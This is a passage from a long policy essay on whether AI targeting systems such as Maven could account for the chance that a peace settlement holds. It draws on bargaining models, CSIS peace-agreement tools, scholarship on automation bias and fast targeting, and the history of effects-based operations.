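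A model would need to record whether the settlement has a guarantor and whether the guarantor's promise is believable. According to Walter, the guarantor must have its own interest in the peace, enough force to punish a violation, and a way to show its resolve, such as troops stationed where the fighters assemble. Destroying the only airfield where those troops could land would hurt the settlement even if it harmed no one in the enemy government.

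Domestic politics also matters. Elizabeth Stanley, whose book Slantchev reviews alongside Reiter's, says that leaders may profit from a war, learn too little from its course, or want to stop but find that allies or rivals prevent them. She and Reiter give different explanations for why the Korean War went on for another 15 months after the front had stalemated, when prisoners of war were the only issue blocking a ceasefire. Slantchev finds problems with both explanations, and he thinks the theories are still so sparse that historians can fit the facts to almost any of them. Designers could take a list of factors from this research, but not the weight to give each one in a particular war.

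### The depot and the commander

The basic quantities are enough to show how a settlement could change a ranking. Suppose the prize is again worth 100, the attacker would win with probability 0.60, and war costs each side 10. The attacker would accept any deal that gives it more than 50, and the defender would accept any deal that gives the attacker less than 70. The two sides settle at the midpoint, 60. If the deal breaks down, they return to a war that is worth 50 to the attacker.

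Let *h* be the probability that the deal holds. The attacker's expected value is:

*V* = *h* × (value of the deal) + (1 − *h*) × (value of renewed war)

With *h* at 0.7, *V* is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 50 = 57. The attacker can now strike a depot or kill the one commander who could enforce a ceasefire. Striking the depot raises the attacker's chance of winning to 0.61 and does not affect *h*. Killing the commander raises that chance to 0.62 but cuts *h* to 0.3.

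| | No strike | Strike the depot | Kill the commander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Acceptable deals | 50 to 70 | 51 to 71 | 52 to 72 |
| Midpoint deal | 60 | 61 | 62 |
| Value of renewed war | 50 | 51 | 52 |
| Chance that the deal holds | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Expected value | 57 | 58 | 55 |

Ranking the targets by battlefield gain puts the commander first, but the depot comes first once the ranking also counts the settlement. By that second ranking, killing the commander is worse than leaving both targets alone, because it makes renewed war much more likely, even though it gets the attacker a better deal and a better position if war resumes.

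In this example the formula simplifies to *V* = 100*p* − 10 × (1 − *h*), so one percentage point on the chance of winning is worth as much as ten on the chance that the deal holds. Compared with the depot strike, killing the commander raises the chance of winning by one percentage point and lowers the chance that the deal holds by forty.

The result depends on the figure of 0.3. If the probability that the deal holds after the commander's death is above 0.6, killing him is worth more than the depot. At 0.65, for example, it is worth 58.5, against 58 for the depot. The threshold also depends on how much each side loses by fighting. It rises to 0.65 if each side loses 20, and falls to 0.5 if each loses 5.

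The staff only needs to know whether the probability is above or below 0.6, which makes this easier than it may seem. Three analysts who put it at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 disagree considerably, but all their estimates favour the depot. If one analyst estimated 0.5 and another 0.7, the software should report that the ranking depends on whose estimate is used.

The example assumes that the two sides will reach a deal and that a renewed war would be like the old one. It counts only value to the attacker, so civilian deaths and the legitimacy of the new order matter only if they affect one of the numbers. A real model would have to relax these assumptions, and each change would add something to estimate.

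### Estimating whether a deal would hold

A modeller looking for *h* might start with research on the killing of leaders. *Lasting peace or temporary calm?*, a study of civil wars, found that killing or capturing a rebel leader tended to end a war through a decline in fighting rather than outright government victory, and had no effect on the chance that the war would restart. *Does Decapitation Work?* (Johnston 2012) found that campaigns were more likely to end quickly when governments succeeded in removing insurgent leaders. According to the Belfer Center's summary, Johnston used failed attempts for comparison. Attempts often fail for reasons unrelated to the course of the war, which makes it easier to separate the effect of removing a leader from the circumstances that led a government to try.

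Putting these findings straight into the model would change the ranking. If removing a leader has no effect on whether war returns, *h* stays at 0.7, and killing the commander is worth 59, more than any other option in the example. The studies are about insurgents, and the return of a civil war differs somewhat from the collapse of a deal between states. More importantly, the studies report averages, while the estimate of 0.3 comes from facts about this commander, who is talking to mediators and is the only officer all the brigades would obey. An intelligence officer or a diplomat may know these facts, but a model that uses only averages would recommend killing him.

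This suggests that a person who knows the case should be able to overrule an estimate the software bases on past wars. CSET similarly warns that data about war are too scarce to support many predictions, and that traditional intelligence methods may be more useful because they draw on a richer understanding of the context.

### CSIS's tools for Ukraine

The Futures Lab at CSIS has built software that deals directly with peace terms. For *Machine Learning Meets War Termination*, published in February 2025, Benjamin Jensen and Ian Reynolds used a language model to study how the war in Ukraine might end. They worked on Donovan, a platform made by Scale AI, which is also building Thunderforge. Before the model answered, the software searched 79 news articles about possible talks and 333 peace agreements from 1989 to 2018, then gave the model the relevant passages, a method known as retrieval-augmented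 generation.

The researchers asked the model what past agreements had in common, what the articles said about Ukraine, and what might obstruct a deal. Then they asked for three draft agreements:

- The minimal draft had a ceasefire and a Russian withdrawal, but no security guarantees and no monitoring.
- The moderate draft added a buffer zone, international monitors, a non-aggression pact and Ukrainian neutrality, and Ukraine did not recover all its land.
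- The comprehensive draft had Russia leave all disputed territory and sign a mutual defence pact with Ukraine.

A defence pact with its invader is an odd way to protect a country. When the researchers asked for a version closer to Ukraine's interests, the model dropped the pact but proposed that Ukraine stay non-aligned while keeping the option to join NATO. The researchers note that it is unclear how these two terms fit together.

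In terms of the bargaining example, these drafts describe the deal but include little about *h*. The minimal draft calls for Russia to leave but contains nothing to stop it coming back, which is the commitment problem. CSIS itself says that the output lacked detail on monitoring, verification and security guarantees. It also found that, without precise instructions, the model tended towards compromises that suited neither Ukraine nor the United States. The researchers set a political weight by typing a sentence that told the model to favour Ukraine. An interviewee in Michigan Public's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* (2025) said of software generally that its writers' "biases come with it".

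CSIS later compared an AI model's answers with expert surveys, and its *What Could a Trump Peace Plan in Ukraine Look Like?* reports that avoiding legal recognition of Russian control over occupied land was critical for Ukraine in both. This agreement is reassuring but fairly weak evidence, because the model draws on the kind of treaties and commentary that the experts read. IFIT, an institute that works on peace negotiations, found in July 2025 that all the major language models gave dangerous advice about conflicts. CSIS recommends that experts check the output and treats these tools as aids to analysis.

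The second tool relies more on numbers than on text. CSIS's *Strategic Headwinds* offers a Peace Agreement Simulator with 20 possible terms, covering territory, security, the economy and justice. Policy specialists and people close to the talks estimated, on a scale from 0 to 10, how satisfied Ukraine, Russia, the United States and Europe would each be with each term and how willing they would be to compromise on it. A statistical model allowed for differences between the raters. As a user adds terms to a draft, a chart shows both scores for each party and marks the level of satisfaction below which that party would probably leave the talks. A button highlights terms that might be worth changing.

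CSIS based this minimum on each party's best alternative to an agreement. For a state at war, the alternative is to keep fighting, so the minimum corresponds to one end of Fearon's bargaining range. But that range moves when a strike changes the chance of winning, while the simulator's scores stay the same until someone surveys the experts again. The scores also measure whether a party likes the terms, not whether it will keep them. As far as the public descriptions show, neither tool is connected to targeting software.

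### Constraints

A designer who wanted to bring a settlement into targeting could start with a constraint, such as discarding any strike that leaves the deal with less than an even chance of holding. In the example, this rule would remove the commander and keep the depot. The system would need estimates of *h* for every target, and these would be hard to produce. A simpler rule forbids strikes on named people or places, as a no-strike list does, but someone has to know which names belong on the list and when to remove them.

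A constraint forbids an action however large the gain. If killing the commander raised the chance of winning from 0.60 to 0.90 and cut *h* to 0.3, it would be worth 83 in the example, far more than the depot, but either rule would still forbid it. A workable constraint therefore needs a quick route to a political authority who can grant an exception.

### Several objectives side by side

The CSIS simulator shows several scores at once and leaves the choice to the user, and a targeting system could do the same. It would list the depot with a 0.61 chance of winning and a 0.7 chance that the deal holds, and the commander with 0.62 and 0.3. It could drop a third target with 0.60 and 0.5, because the depot is better on both measures, but it would not rank the depot against the commander.

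This method needs estimates, preferably with ranges, but nobody has to decide in advance how much a settlement is worth. The commander judges that while looking at the trade-off. The difficulty is the amount of information, since twenty terms, four parties and two scores make 160 numbers for one set of peace terms. A staff with hundreds of targets could show perhaps two or three political measures for each, and choosing them would itself be a political judgment.

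### Weights from policymakers

If the software must produce a single ranking, someone has to set the weight *w*. Analysts can estimate it by asking policymakers questions such as "Would you give up one percentage point on our chance of winning to make a ceasefire twenty points more likely to hold?" If a minister says no, the analysts offer thirty points, then forty, until the minister accepts. The depot ranks above the commander for any minister who would accept fewer than forty points, because the two strikes differ by forty. In the bargaining example the figure is ten, which follows from the assumed cost of the war.

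The system then needs the minister's time as well as the estimates, and the answers must be kept current because the weight, like termination criteria, can change during a war. A figure recorded in March may be wrong by June. CSIS took its scores from specialists, who are easier to survey than ministers but have no authority to decide what a country will give up for peace. Fearon's account of private information also implies a security risk. A government bargains better when the enemy does not know the least it would accept, so the enemy would have a strong reason to steal any record of how much the government would give up for a ceasefire.

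### Alerts about negotiations

An alert requires the least knowledge, because nobody has to estimate *h* or set a weight. When an analyst nominates a target that matters to negotiations, the software shows a warning and sends the case to an official who can decide. The system needs only a list of the people, places and communication links that the talks depend on, and an official to answer referrals.

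Compiling that list may be difficult because the people who know most about talks have good reasons not to share what they know. Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds, in *AI and the Future of Mediation*, report on a workshop with more than 45 mediators and technology experts, where trust, confidentiality and misrepresentation were central worries about using AI. These worries were about tools for the mediators' own work. Giving a mediator's contacts to one side's targeting staff would be much more sensitive, and could make the other side stop trusting the mediator.

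The software could hide the reason for an alert and show only an instruction to refer the case. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose something similar for air orders, where AI tools would automatically apply release rules and produce a suitable version for each foreign partner. Hiding the reason would help, but an experienced analyst may still guess it from an unexplained warning beside a missile general's name.

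Protection also creates an incentive to cheat. If enemy commanders learn that contact with a mediator keeps them off the target list, some will open a channel they don't intend to use. Diplomats would have to check that each channel was still active and remove the warning when it was not. They would also have to answer the targeting staff's questions at any hour, often before the target moved.

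## Two objections: politics cannot be modelled, and fast targeting crowds it out

Every design in the previous section needs a fact or an estimate about the settlement, and an officer with enough time to act on it. Sceptics about modelling doubt that anyone can supply reliable estimates. Critics of fast targeting doubt that the officer will have time to act on even perfect estimates.

### Prediction and judgment

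The sceptics' best-known argument comes from the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay. Their *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020) divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction here means using available information to fill in what is missing, which includes recognising a tank in a photograph as well as forecasting a battle. Judgment means deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) illustrates the difference with the decision to take an umbrella. A weather model can give the chance of rain, but the decision also depends on how much you mind getting wet and how much you mind carrying the umbrella.

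Choosing between striking the depot and killing the commander requires predicting *h*, the chance that the deal holds, and judging the weight *w*, which cannot be learned from any amount of data about past wars.

Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by how much data there is and how hard the judgment is:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear judgment** | Machines have the advantage (supply, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
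| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

A political settlement belongs in the bottom right. Data on settlements are scarce. CSIS's study of Ukraine drew on a few hundred peace agreements and Walter's study on a few dozen civil wars, whereas an image classifier can train on millions of pictures. The judgment is also difficult, because ministers, generals and allies disagree about what peace is worth.

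The table also shows a problem with the simpler designs. "Never strike a person who is in contact with mediators" is a clear judgment, but the system will seldom have complete data on who is in contact with them. The rule therefore belongs in the top right, where a machine follows a precise instruction using poor information. The system would pass the missile general as a permissible target without indicating that data was missing.

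Goldfarb and Lindsay expect demand for judgment to grow as AI makes prediction easier, just as people want more butter when bread gets cheaper. They do not conclude that armed forces should avoid AI. If a commander can settle the judgment beforehand, one decision covers thousands of cases, as when a no-strike list protects every hospital, and authority moves up the chain of command. If the cases differ too much, people lower down have to judge each one, and they need to understand the politics well enough to do it. The general's case is of this second kind, since no minister could have written a rule about him before the mediators called.

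### What AI borrows from peace

In his later article, Lindsay argues that AI works so well in business because it can rely on institutions, such as common data standards, enforceable agreements and organisations whose members broadly agree on what they want. A ride-hailing company has good maps, records of earlier trips and a settled business model, and it leaves the passenger's safety to the driver. War undermines these conditions because enemies hide and falsify data, and allies, ministries and armed services quarrel over what they are fighting for.

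He checks the argument against eight conditions for successful machine learning, which the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell published in 2017. War seems to meet one of them, a tolerance for error, although not in a hostage rescue or a nuclear crisis. It fails most of the others. One condition is that what a program learns should not change quickly, but enemies adapt. Another is that nobody should need a detailed explanation of the decision, but commanders question their staffs and sometimes have to answer to a court. A third is clear feedback on a well-defined goal, but war aims are vague, disputed and liable to change, so armed forces measure their own performance instead.

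Testing is also a problem. Lindsay revives an argument by the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned from a panel on the software for Ronald Reagan's missile-defence programme. Parnas wrote in 1985 that the enemy could change its weapons on the day of battle, and that nobody could test the system under realistic conditions before relying on it. A settlement model has the same weakness. Its designers can check it against past wars, but the war they built it for will happen only once, and an enemy who knew of the model would have good reason to feed it false information.

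Lindsay goes further and treats the outbreak of war as proof that politics has become unpredictable. He reasons that if both sides understood the balance of power and interests, they would make a deal, so at least one of them must be confused. This is too strong, because two governments with a commitment problem can agree on every probability and still fight. Such a war is hard to end, but a modeller could understand why.

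His advice to "prepare to be disappointed by AI" now also looks wrong on finding and striking targets, given how extensively US forces used Maven in Iran. His account of what AI depends on has held up better. In the podcast *AI Targeting Systems Are Coming* (Klonick, Feldstein and Patja, 2026), Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment says that AI targeting requires surveillance networks, data pipelines and battle-management software, so an army cannot get it by downloading a model. The United States has spent years building these systems to locate potential targets, but no public source describes a comparable effort to record what would make an enemy keep a ceasefire.

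### Past patterns and best explanations

Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, make a broader claim, which covers tactics as well as strategy. They argue that machine learning relies on induction, or generalising from past cases, while command relies on abduction, or inferring the best explanation of puzzling facts. In their view neither can replace the other, so more data and computing power will not help.

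Suppose the missile general's headquarters stops sending radio messages. If headquarters in past wars usually went silent before an attack, an analyst could infer by induction that an attack is coming. An officer who remembers that the general missed a parade last week, and that a neighbouring country has just closed a hotel to the public, might guess that the general is abroad meeting the mediators. This guess explains all three facts, although no run of similar cases supports it.

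*Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* (2025), a study of AI in planning, retells an old soldiers' joke that illustrates a related point. In this apocryphal story, American officials fed their data on Vietnam into a computer and asked when they would win. They came back after the weekend to find a card that read, "You won in 1965."

Hunter and Bowen wrote about the machine learning of 2023, and their "never" is hard to defend now. A current language model, given the silent radio, the parade and the hotel, can easily suggest a secret meeting as one explanation. It is less certain that the model would pick the right explanation, or notice unprompted that there is something to explain. In the MA-Bench planning test, models did much worse when they had to infer a point than when a document stated it. That is a serious weakness in a planning tool, but it is a matter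 of degree and could change with the next model.

### Who decides what counts as success

All these arguments go back to Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general whose *On War* was published in 1832, after his death. He held that war continues policy by other means, so its purpose comes from outside the fighting, and military success has value only as far as it serves that purpose. A designer therefore cannot derive the objective function from military data. The data may show which plan destroys the most launchers, but not whether destroying them was worth doing.

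The ethicist Neil Renic thinks a model could not learn a war's purpose by training on past successes and failures. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, argues that there is no universal scale of military success. For Ukraine, success might mean retaking Crimea, recovering the land Russia has seized since 2022, or surviving as an independent state. Deterring an enemy, destroying one and turning one into an ally have all counted as victory somewhere, so a database that labels them all "success" puts unlike outcomes in one category.

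Renic uses Libya as an example of a correct answer to the wrong question. In 2011, a good forecasting system would have correctly predicted that NATO and its partners would defeat Muammar Gaddafi's forces, but the country then fell apart politically. Renic fears that such systems will encourage leaders to treat war as an engineering problem and to stop asking what a just peace would be and how much should be sacrificed for it.

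Supporters of political software can partly answer this by pointing out that ranking strikes in one war doesn't require a scale that fits every war. A government can write down its own definition of success, and if its ministers disagree, the software can produce one ranking for each definition. A Ukrainian staff could then see which targets rank near the top under all three aims and which matter only for Crimea. But the more closely a definition fits one war, the fewer past wars designers can use to estimate the chance of achieving it.

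The whole line of scepticism bears hardest on forecasts and objectives, and has much less force against a note in the general's file.

### People judge wars badly too

The obvious reply is that people have an awful record at this. Renic himself writes that people who fight wars have always overestimated their chances and underestimated the losses, in wars of self-defence and humanitarian intervention as well as wars of conquest. He adds that leaders have fought out of revenge, fear and frustration. Experts have also underestimated a side's chances, as in February 2022, when both Russian and Western analysts widely expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine quickly.

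A decision aid can be useful even if it is wrong about politics, as long as its users are less wrong than they would be without it. Even a crude model might have prompted American planners in 2003 to consider who would govern Iraq, which would have been better than leaving the aftermath of the invasion to someone else.

Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who helped start Project Maven, thinks the Pentagon sometimes held machines to a higher standard than people. At *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, a Council on Foreign Relations panel about three months into the war, he said that human bias worried him as much as uncritical reliance on machines. He wants reviewers to compare the performance of people alone, machines alone, and the two together.

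Analysts did better than Maven when the two were compared at labelling images. There is hardly any data for a similar comparison of political judgment. To score forecasts of ceasefires, researchers would need many forecasts made in advance by people with and without the software, and then years to see which deals lasted. Until someone does this, the claims that decision aids would improve political judgment and that they cannot are about equally well supported.

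Planning staffs that all use the same model may also share its misreading of an enemy and take their agreement as confirmation. Without a shared model, they may misread the enemy in different ways and argue about who is right.

Some enthusiasts would accept more risk than this. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that advanced AI should shape command decisions at the operational and strategic levels, while acknowledging that humans will often be unable to understand the systems' most decisive recommendations. A commander might reasonably follow an opaque recommendation about fuel, because the depot's supply will soon show whether it was sound. Following an opaque recommendation to kill a general is harder to justify, because nobody could check beforehand whether it took the peace talks into account.

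### How output displaces strategy

Critics of fast targeting could grant that a settlement model works and still expect it to change little. Feldstein (2026), in *The Unintended Consequences of Iran’s Asymmetric Strategy and America’s AI War*, gives the fullest recent version of their argument, which begins with the effort needed to produce a target. Maven can now supply the coordinates, recommend a weapon and draft a legal justification, all in "four clicks". According to a book on Project Maven that Feldstein quotes, the number of targets the United States could hit in a day rose from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and then to 5,000 when language models were added to the system.

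Greater capacity leaves less time to review each target unless the staff grows at the same rate. Suppose a headquarters has 20 officers who each spend ten hours a day reviewing targets, for a total of 12,000 minutes a day.

| Targets per day | Minutes of review per target |
|---|---|
| 100 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 12 |
| 5,000 | 2.4 |

If an officer needs one hour to put a question to the foreign ministry, this staff could ask about every target at the old rate in half its working day. At 1,000 targets, asking about all of them would take five times the staff's available hours.

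Some of the work that Maven removed was waste, such as copying data between spreadsheets. But Feldstein points out that other delays were deliberate checks, such as a sign-off before a target could move to the next phase, and he argues that the Pentagon removed some of these too. He adds that when an officer has about seventy seconds to decide, the design favours approval, even if confidence in the target is low. This is plausible, because an officer can approve with a click but needs time to find a reason to refuse.

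The seventy-second figure, however, comes from the army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour. Nobody has published measurements of how long American officers took in Iran. Shanahan also distinguishes deliberate targets, which a staff nominates and vets in advance, from dynamic ones, which appear during operations and may go from discovery to approval in a few minutes. Taking seventy seconds for final approval would be alarming for a dynamic target, but might be reasonable for a bunker that analysts had studied for a month and rechecked that morning.

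The argument also applies to what headquarters report, since strikes are easy to count and the count rises every day. In *Iran*, a ChinaTalk podcast episode from the second week of the war, Shashank Joshi of *The Economist* complained that officials kept announcing totals as if going from 3,000 targets to 6,000 were "twice the winning". He wanted to hear about effects, such as whether ships could use the Strait of Hormuz. In NATO's terms, officials were presenting a measure of performance as a measure of effectiveness.

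When leaders announce a total as progress, pressure to increase it soon follows. Shanahan said that in every American conflict, after about two weeks of working through the deliberate target list, commanders start asking for more targets. This pressure predates AI, but targeting staffs used to be too slow to satisfy it, and faster ones can. Shanahan responded to the boast of a thousand targets a day by asking, "It's to do what?" He said that ten might be enough if they were the right targets.

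People used to have to ask this question because they could not strike every target. An air force that can hit only 100 of 2,000 targets has to argue about which 100, and that gives someone a chance to mention the peace talks. The chance is smaller when it can hit all 2,000 within a few days, because there is less to argue about.

This is a particular problem for adding political weight to a ranking. Suppose the software gives a lasting ceasefire a generous weight, which moves the missile general from first place to 150th on a list of 200. He survives if the air force can strike only 50 of the targets, but if it can strike 200 a day, he is killed later the same day. A ranking protects a target only while strikes are scarce. A constraint would still protect the general, because it takes him off the list, and so would an alert that held up the strike until an official replied. Missile shortages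 may restore some scarcity, but for reasons unrelated to a settlement.

### Trusting the machine

Research on how people use automated advice supports the argument. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, define automation bias as the tendency to trust, accept and follow computer-generated outputs. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe related problems. Officers check less when a system combines many analytical steps into one recommendation. They accept advice more readily when it matches what they already believed. They may gradually hand their reasoning over to the system and then lose the skill to reason without it.

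Feldstein's main example is Lavender, the Israeli rating system. He writes that it marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza, that officers sometimes took only twenty seconds to authorise a strike, and that about 10% of its identifications were wrong. He infers that thousands of civilians were killed or wounded by mistake. The figures don't establish this, because 10% of 37,000 is 3,700 people wrongly listed, and being listed was not the same as being struck. The Israeli military disputes the entire underlying account of Lavender.

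Twenty-second reviews do not by themselves prove automation bias, since an officer might be quick because the evidence is clear. To measure the bias, an experimenter would secretly add targets known to be wrong to the list and compare how many of them officers approve with and without the machine's recommendation.

If the bias is strong, political alerts could backfire. Once the software marks some targets as important to negotiations, officers may assume that an unmarked target is politically harmless. The general whose talks are too secret for the database would then be in more danger than before, because nobody would think to ask about him. The field should therefore read "not checked" by default until an official has checked it.

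Erskine and Miller are concerned with an earlier decision, whether to go to war at all. AI already influences it indirectly, through the intelligence that leaders read, and they expect more direct use soon. A cabinet rarely faces this decision and can take days over it, so it is under little pressure from the number of decisions it has to make. They worry instead that leaders will defer to AI. A language model's answer can read like the result of careful moral reflection, and a leader who takes it that way may be tempted to shift responsibility to the system. Renic thinks AI is more likely to inform limited uses of force, such as a single raid or missile strike, than the decision to start a large war. These choices are closer to targeting decisions, and a government that makes many of them may drift into a war it never debated.

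All of this concerns particular uses of particular systems. Wood and colleagues warn that criticisms of one kind of military AI do not always apply to another. A diplomat who spends an afternoon with CSIS's peace simulator is under no pressure to approve anything within seventy seconds, and nobody will report the simulator's daily output of draft treaties.

### Where the saved time goes

Commanders describe the same speed as an advantage. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in March 2026 that AI had cut work that took hours or days to seconds, and that it helped leaders make the right decisions faster than the enemy. He added that a human always makes the final decision on what to strike, according to Harding (2026) in *AI at war in Iran*. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House,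 mentions a further hope that "in a perfect world" people could leave technical details to the system and spend more time on strategic choices.

If software does nine-tenths of the work on each target, officers who still handle 100 targets a day would have most of their day free for the foreign ministry's questions, but they would save no time if they handled 1,000. Shanahan used to say that he wanted targeting specialists and intelligence analysts to have more time to review their work. He told the panel that he was no longer sure this would happen, because the pressure to "do more, do more, do more" had become so intense.

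Armed forces could test whether faster targeting crowds out politics. A headquarters could record, before and after it adopts a decision aid, how long officers spend on each target, how many nominations they refuse and why, and how often they consult diplomats. Refusals might fall only because the software proposes better targets, so staff would need to include some deliberately bad ones and see whether officers still refuse them. The headquarters could also check whether the target list changes when political guidance does. If the list stays the same after a government opens talks, the saved time has not gone into strategy.

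A wargame would give a cleaner test. One staff would plan without AI, a second with it, and a third with it but under a daily limit on targets. If the third staff raised more political questions than the second, the problem would be the volume of strikes, not the software. The time savings that Scale AI advertises don't show how planners used the hours they gained.

Feldstein wants armed forces to slow AI-enabled targeting when human oversight has become largely symbolic. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would require an operator to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage of the targeting cycle. Both measures would sacrifice some of the speed the Pentagon bought these systems for, and reviewers still wouldn't have to consider the political settlement unless the review form included a question about it.

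### The questions in dispute

Supporters of political software, sceptics about modelling and critics of fast targeting disagree about five questions, and evidence could at least partly answer most of them.

- **Can anyone predict the political effects of an attack?** Supporters need forecasts good enough to show whether the chance of a lasting deal lies above or below some threshold, such as the 0.6 in the example of the depot. Sceptics think that war rarely allows even this, a view with a military pedigree, since General James Mattis told his command in 2008 to stop using a planning method that relied on such predictions. For critics of fast targeting, a good forecast is still useless if nobody has time to read it.
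- **Can anyone measure political progress during a war?** A model that never learns whether its advice helped cannot improve. If no measure is reliable, leaders will probably go on reporting strikes, which is what critics of fast targeting fear. If a poor measure becomes a target, Goodhart's law applies to it as well.
- **Which political costs can enter a decision to strike?** Sceptics might accept costs that a staff can estimate from physical facts, such as how many people live near a building. The anger of those people, or the loss of a negotiator, is harder to put into a calculation. Critics of fast targeting care more about whether a cost can stop a strike or merely appears beside it.
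- **How do AI models weigh political ends against military ones?** A language model that recommends a plan has traded one against the other, even if nobody set a value for *w*. Goldfarb and Lindsay would leave that judgment to people. Supporters would want to test what the model does by default, and whether instructions can change it.
- **Do leaders supply a stable aim?** All the designs assume that someone can state what the war is for. Six weeks into the Iran war, Evans (2026), in *Tactical Success, Strategic Failure?*, was still asking what its political object was. Software cannot supply an aim that a government has not chosen, and if the aim changes every week, a careful model of last week's aim may be worse than none. A supporter could answer that a compulsory field for the war's purpose would at least show the staff when it was empty.

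## Can the political effects of an attack be predicted?

In the early 2000s, US planners developed a procedure for predicting how action against particular people and places would change an enemy government's behaviour. It was part of effects-based operations, an approach to planning that starts with the change a commander wants in an adversary and works back to the actions that might produce it. General James Mattis banned the method from his command in 2008, and Air Force officers protested. Their dispute is relevant to any software that estimates whether a strike makes a lasting ceasefire more likely.

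### The enemy as a system

The idea came from the US Air Force. In 1988 Colonel John Warden, an air power theorist at the Pentagon, drew the enemy as five concentric rings. Leadership was in the middle, followed by essentials such as electricity and oil, then infrastructure, the population and, on the outside, the armed forces. Each ring had key points, or nodes, on which the rest depended. Warden wanted planners to choose nodes for their influence on the enemy leaders, so an attack on electricity might be worthwhile even if it barely affected the army.

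Warden expressed fighting power as a product:

combat effectiveness = physical strength × moral strength

In Warden's model, morale no longer matters if physical strength falls to zero. This suited Warden, who thought an attacker could in principle know everything about the physical side but admitted that he knew almost nothing about morale. But attacks seldom reduce physical strength to zero. An army cut to 40% of its physical strength keeps 40% of its effectiveness if its morale holds, and 60% if the bombing raises its morale by half. *John Warden and Air Operational Art* (Echevarria, 2021) calls Warden's model materialist because it assumes that attacks on an enemy's material capacity to resist will also reduce its will.

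David Deptula, who worked with Warden before planning the air attacks on Iraq in 1991, showed that the idea could work against a physical system. Early plans used all 16 F-117 stealth aircraft then available against two underground air-defence centres, because weapons experts had calculated that destroying each centre would take eight. Intelligence analysts later found two more centres and a lower tier of smaller ones. *Effects-Based Operations* (Deptula, 2001) recounts that one planner pointed out that if a 2,000-pound bomb hit the other end of their own building, they might survive but they would leave. The Iraqi centres only had to stop working while other aircraft flew past, so the planners cut the attack on each to at most two aircraft-loads. In the first 24 hours of the war, F-117s made 76 attacks in 42 sorties.

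The same reasoning changed how the planners judged results. In February 1991 an intelligence report concluded that the attacks on Iraq's electrical system had missed their objective because not every target had suffered the specified level of damage. But Baghdad had no power, and Deptula's staff had already cut back the strikes because they could keep the power off without destroying the stations.

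Planners call the immediate result of an action its first-order effect. Second-order effects follow from that result, and third-order effects follow from those. If bombs stop a power station, an air-defence centre may lose power, and the gunners who depended on it may then have to fire without its guidance. Deptula's successes were of this kind, and an engineer could have checked each step. He also made a larger claim, that an enemy who loses enough vital systems must either give in or keep losing control. Iraq's government endured this loss of control through 38 days of bombing, and its army left Kuwait only after a ground offensive began.

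### Building the database

US Joint Forces Command, which developed new methods for all the services, tried to turn this way of thinking into a procedure. US Joint Forces Command's *Doctrinal Implications of Operational Net Assessment (ONA)* (2004) describes it. Operational net assessment was the whole effort to build shared knowledge of the adversary, the surroundings and one's own side. System-of-systems analysis was the part that mapped the adversary. A staff would start long before a crisis:

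1. The regional commander chose a country or a possible conflict to study.
2. Analysts described the adversary as six connected systems (political, military, economic, social, infrastructure and information). They recorded nodes, which could be people, places or things, and the links between them.
3. A team from across the staff listed effects the commander might want, worded as things the adversary would or would not do.
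4. The team matched each effect with the nodes that could produce it.
5. It then matched each node with diplomatic, informational, military or economic actions, and noted their secondary and unintended effects.
6. Finally, it added the resources that each action would need.

The result was a database of chains linking effects to nodes, nodes to actions, and actions to resources, recorded with the reasoning behind them. In a crisis, planners would update the database and draw courses of action from it.

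The command's worked example resembles the missile war. An ordinary plan might set the objective of keeping the fictional Straits of Hondo open. Using the new method, the command reworded this as "Red does not prevent shipping", then split it into narrower effects, such as Red not laying mines. Airfields and ports were obvious nodes, since Red could lay mines from aircraft or ships. Red's leader was also a node, as were the leaders of neutral countries, who might put pressure on Red because their countries' trade would suffer.

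The database could represent political effects more fully than the research planners' scoring rules can. An analyst who knew about the missile general's talks could have linked him to both "the brigades stop firing together" and "the enemy keeps a ceasefire", and noted that killing him would bring about the first and prevent the second. But the database did not record how strong each link was. Joint Forces Command listed tools for understanding cause and effect among the project's remaining needs.

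The command also asked, but did not answer, how a commander would know whether Red had decided not to mine the straits or had become unable to. The difference matters for a settlement because a government that has lost its mines can buy more, while one that has decided against using them may keep to that decision after the fleet leaves.

Building a database for one adversary could take up to a year, probably because analysts had to decide which of the many possible links between nodes were relevant. With 50 nodes in each of the six systems, there are 300 nodes, which can form 89,700 links from one node to another and nearly 27 million chains of three nodes. Most of these links and chains are irrelevant.

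Joint Forces Command tested effects-based operations in 2002 in a huge exercise called Millennium Challenge. Participants found the method useful, and according to the final report, it gave the American side a more thorough understanding of the adversary. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, played the adversary. Early in the exercise he sank much of the simulated American fleet in a surprise attack, and the controllers had to restore the ships. He became a fierce critic of the method.

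### From a power station to a government's decision

Attacks on power stations are a good test of such a chain because air forces have tried them so often. In *Strategic Attack of National Electrical Systems*, Griffith (1994) studied the record from the Second World War to the Gulf War and found four arguments for bombing power systems: it would break civilian morale, make the war more damaging for political leaders, hamper the armed forces, or slow weapons production.

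The chain below follows the political arguments. The probabilities are invented, and each assumes that the steps above it have happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Bombs stop the power station | 0.95 |
| The capital loses power | 0.90 |
| The loss causes serious hardship | 0.60 |
| The hardship puts pressure on the government to end the war | 0.30 |
| The government accepts the attacker's terms | 0.40 |

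Multiplying these probabilities gives a chance of about 6% that the attack will lead to the political result. If engineers studied the grid until the first two steps were certain, the chance would rise only to about 7%. Better data on the physical steps hardly helps because the later steps are the least likely to happen.

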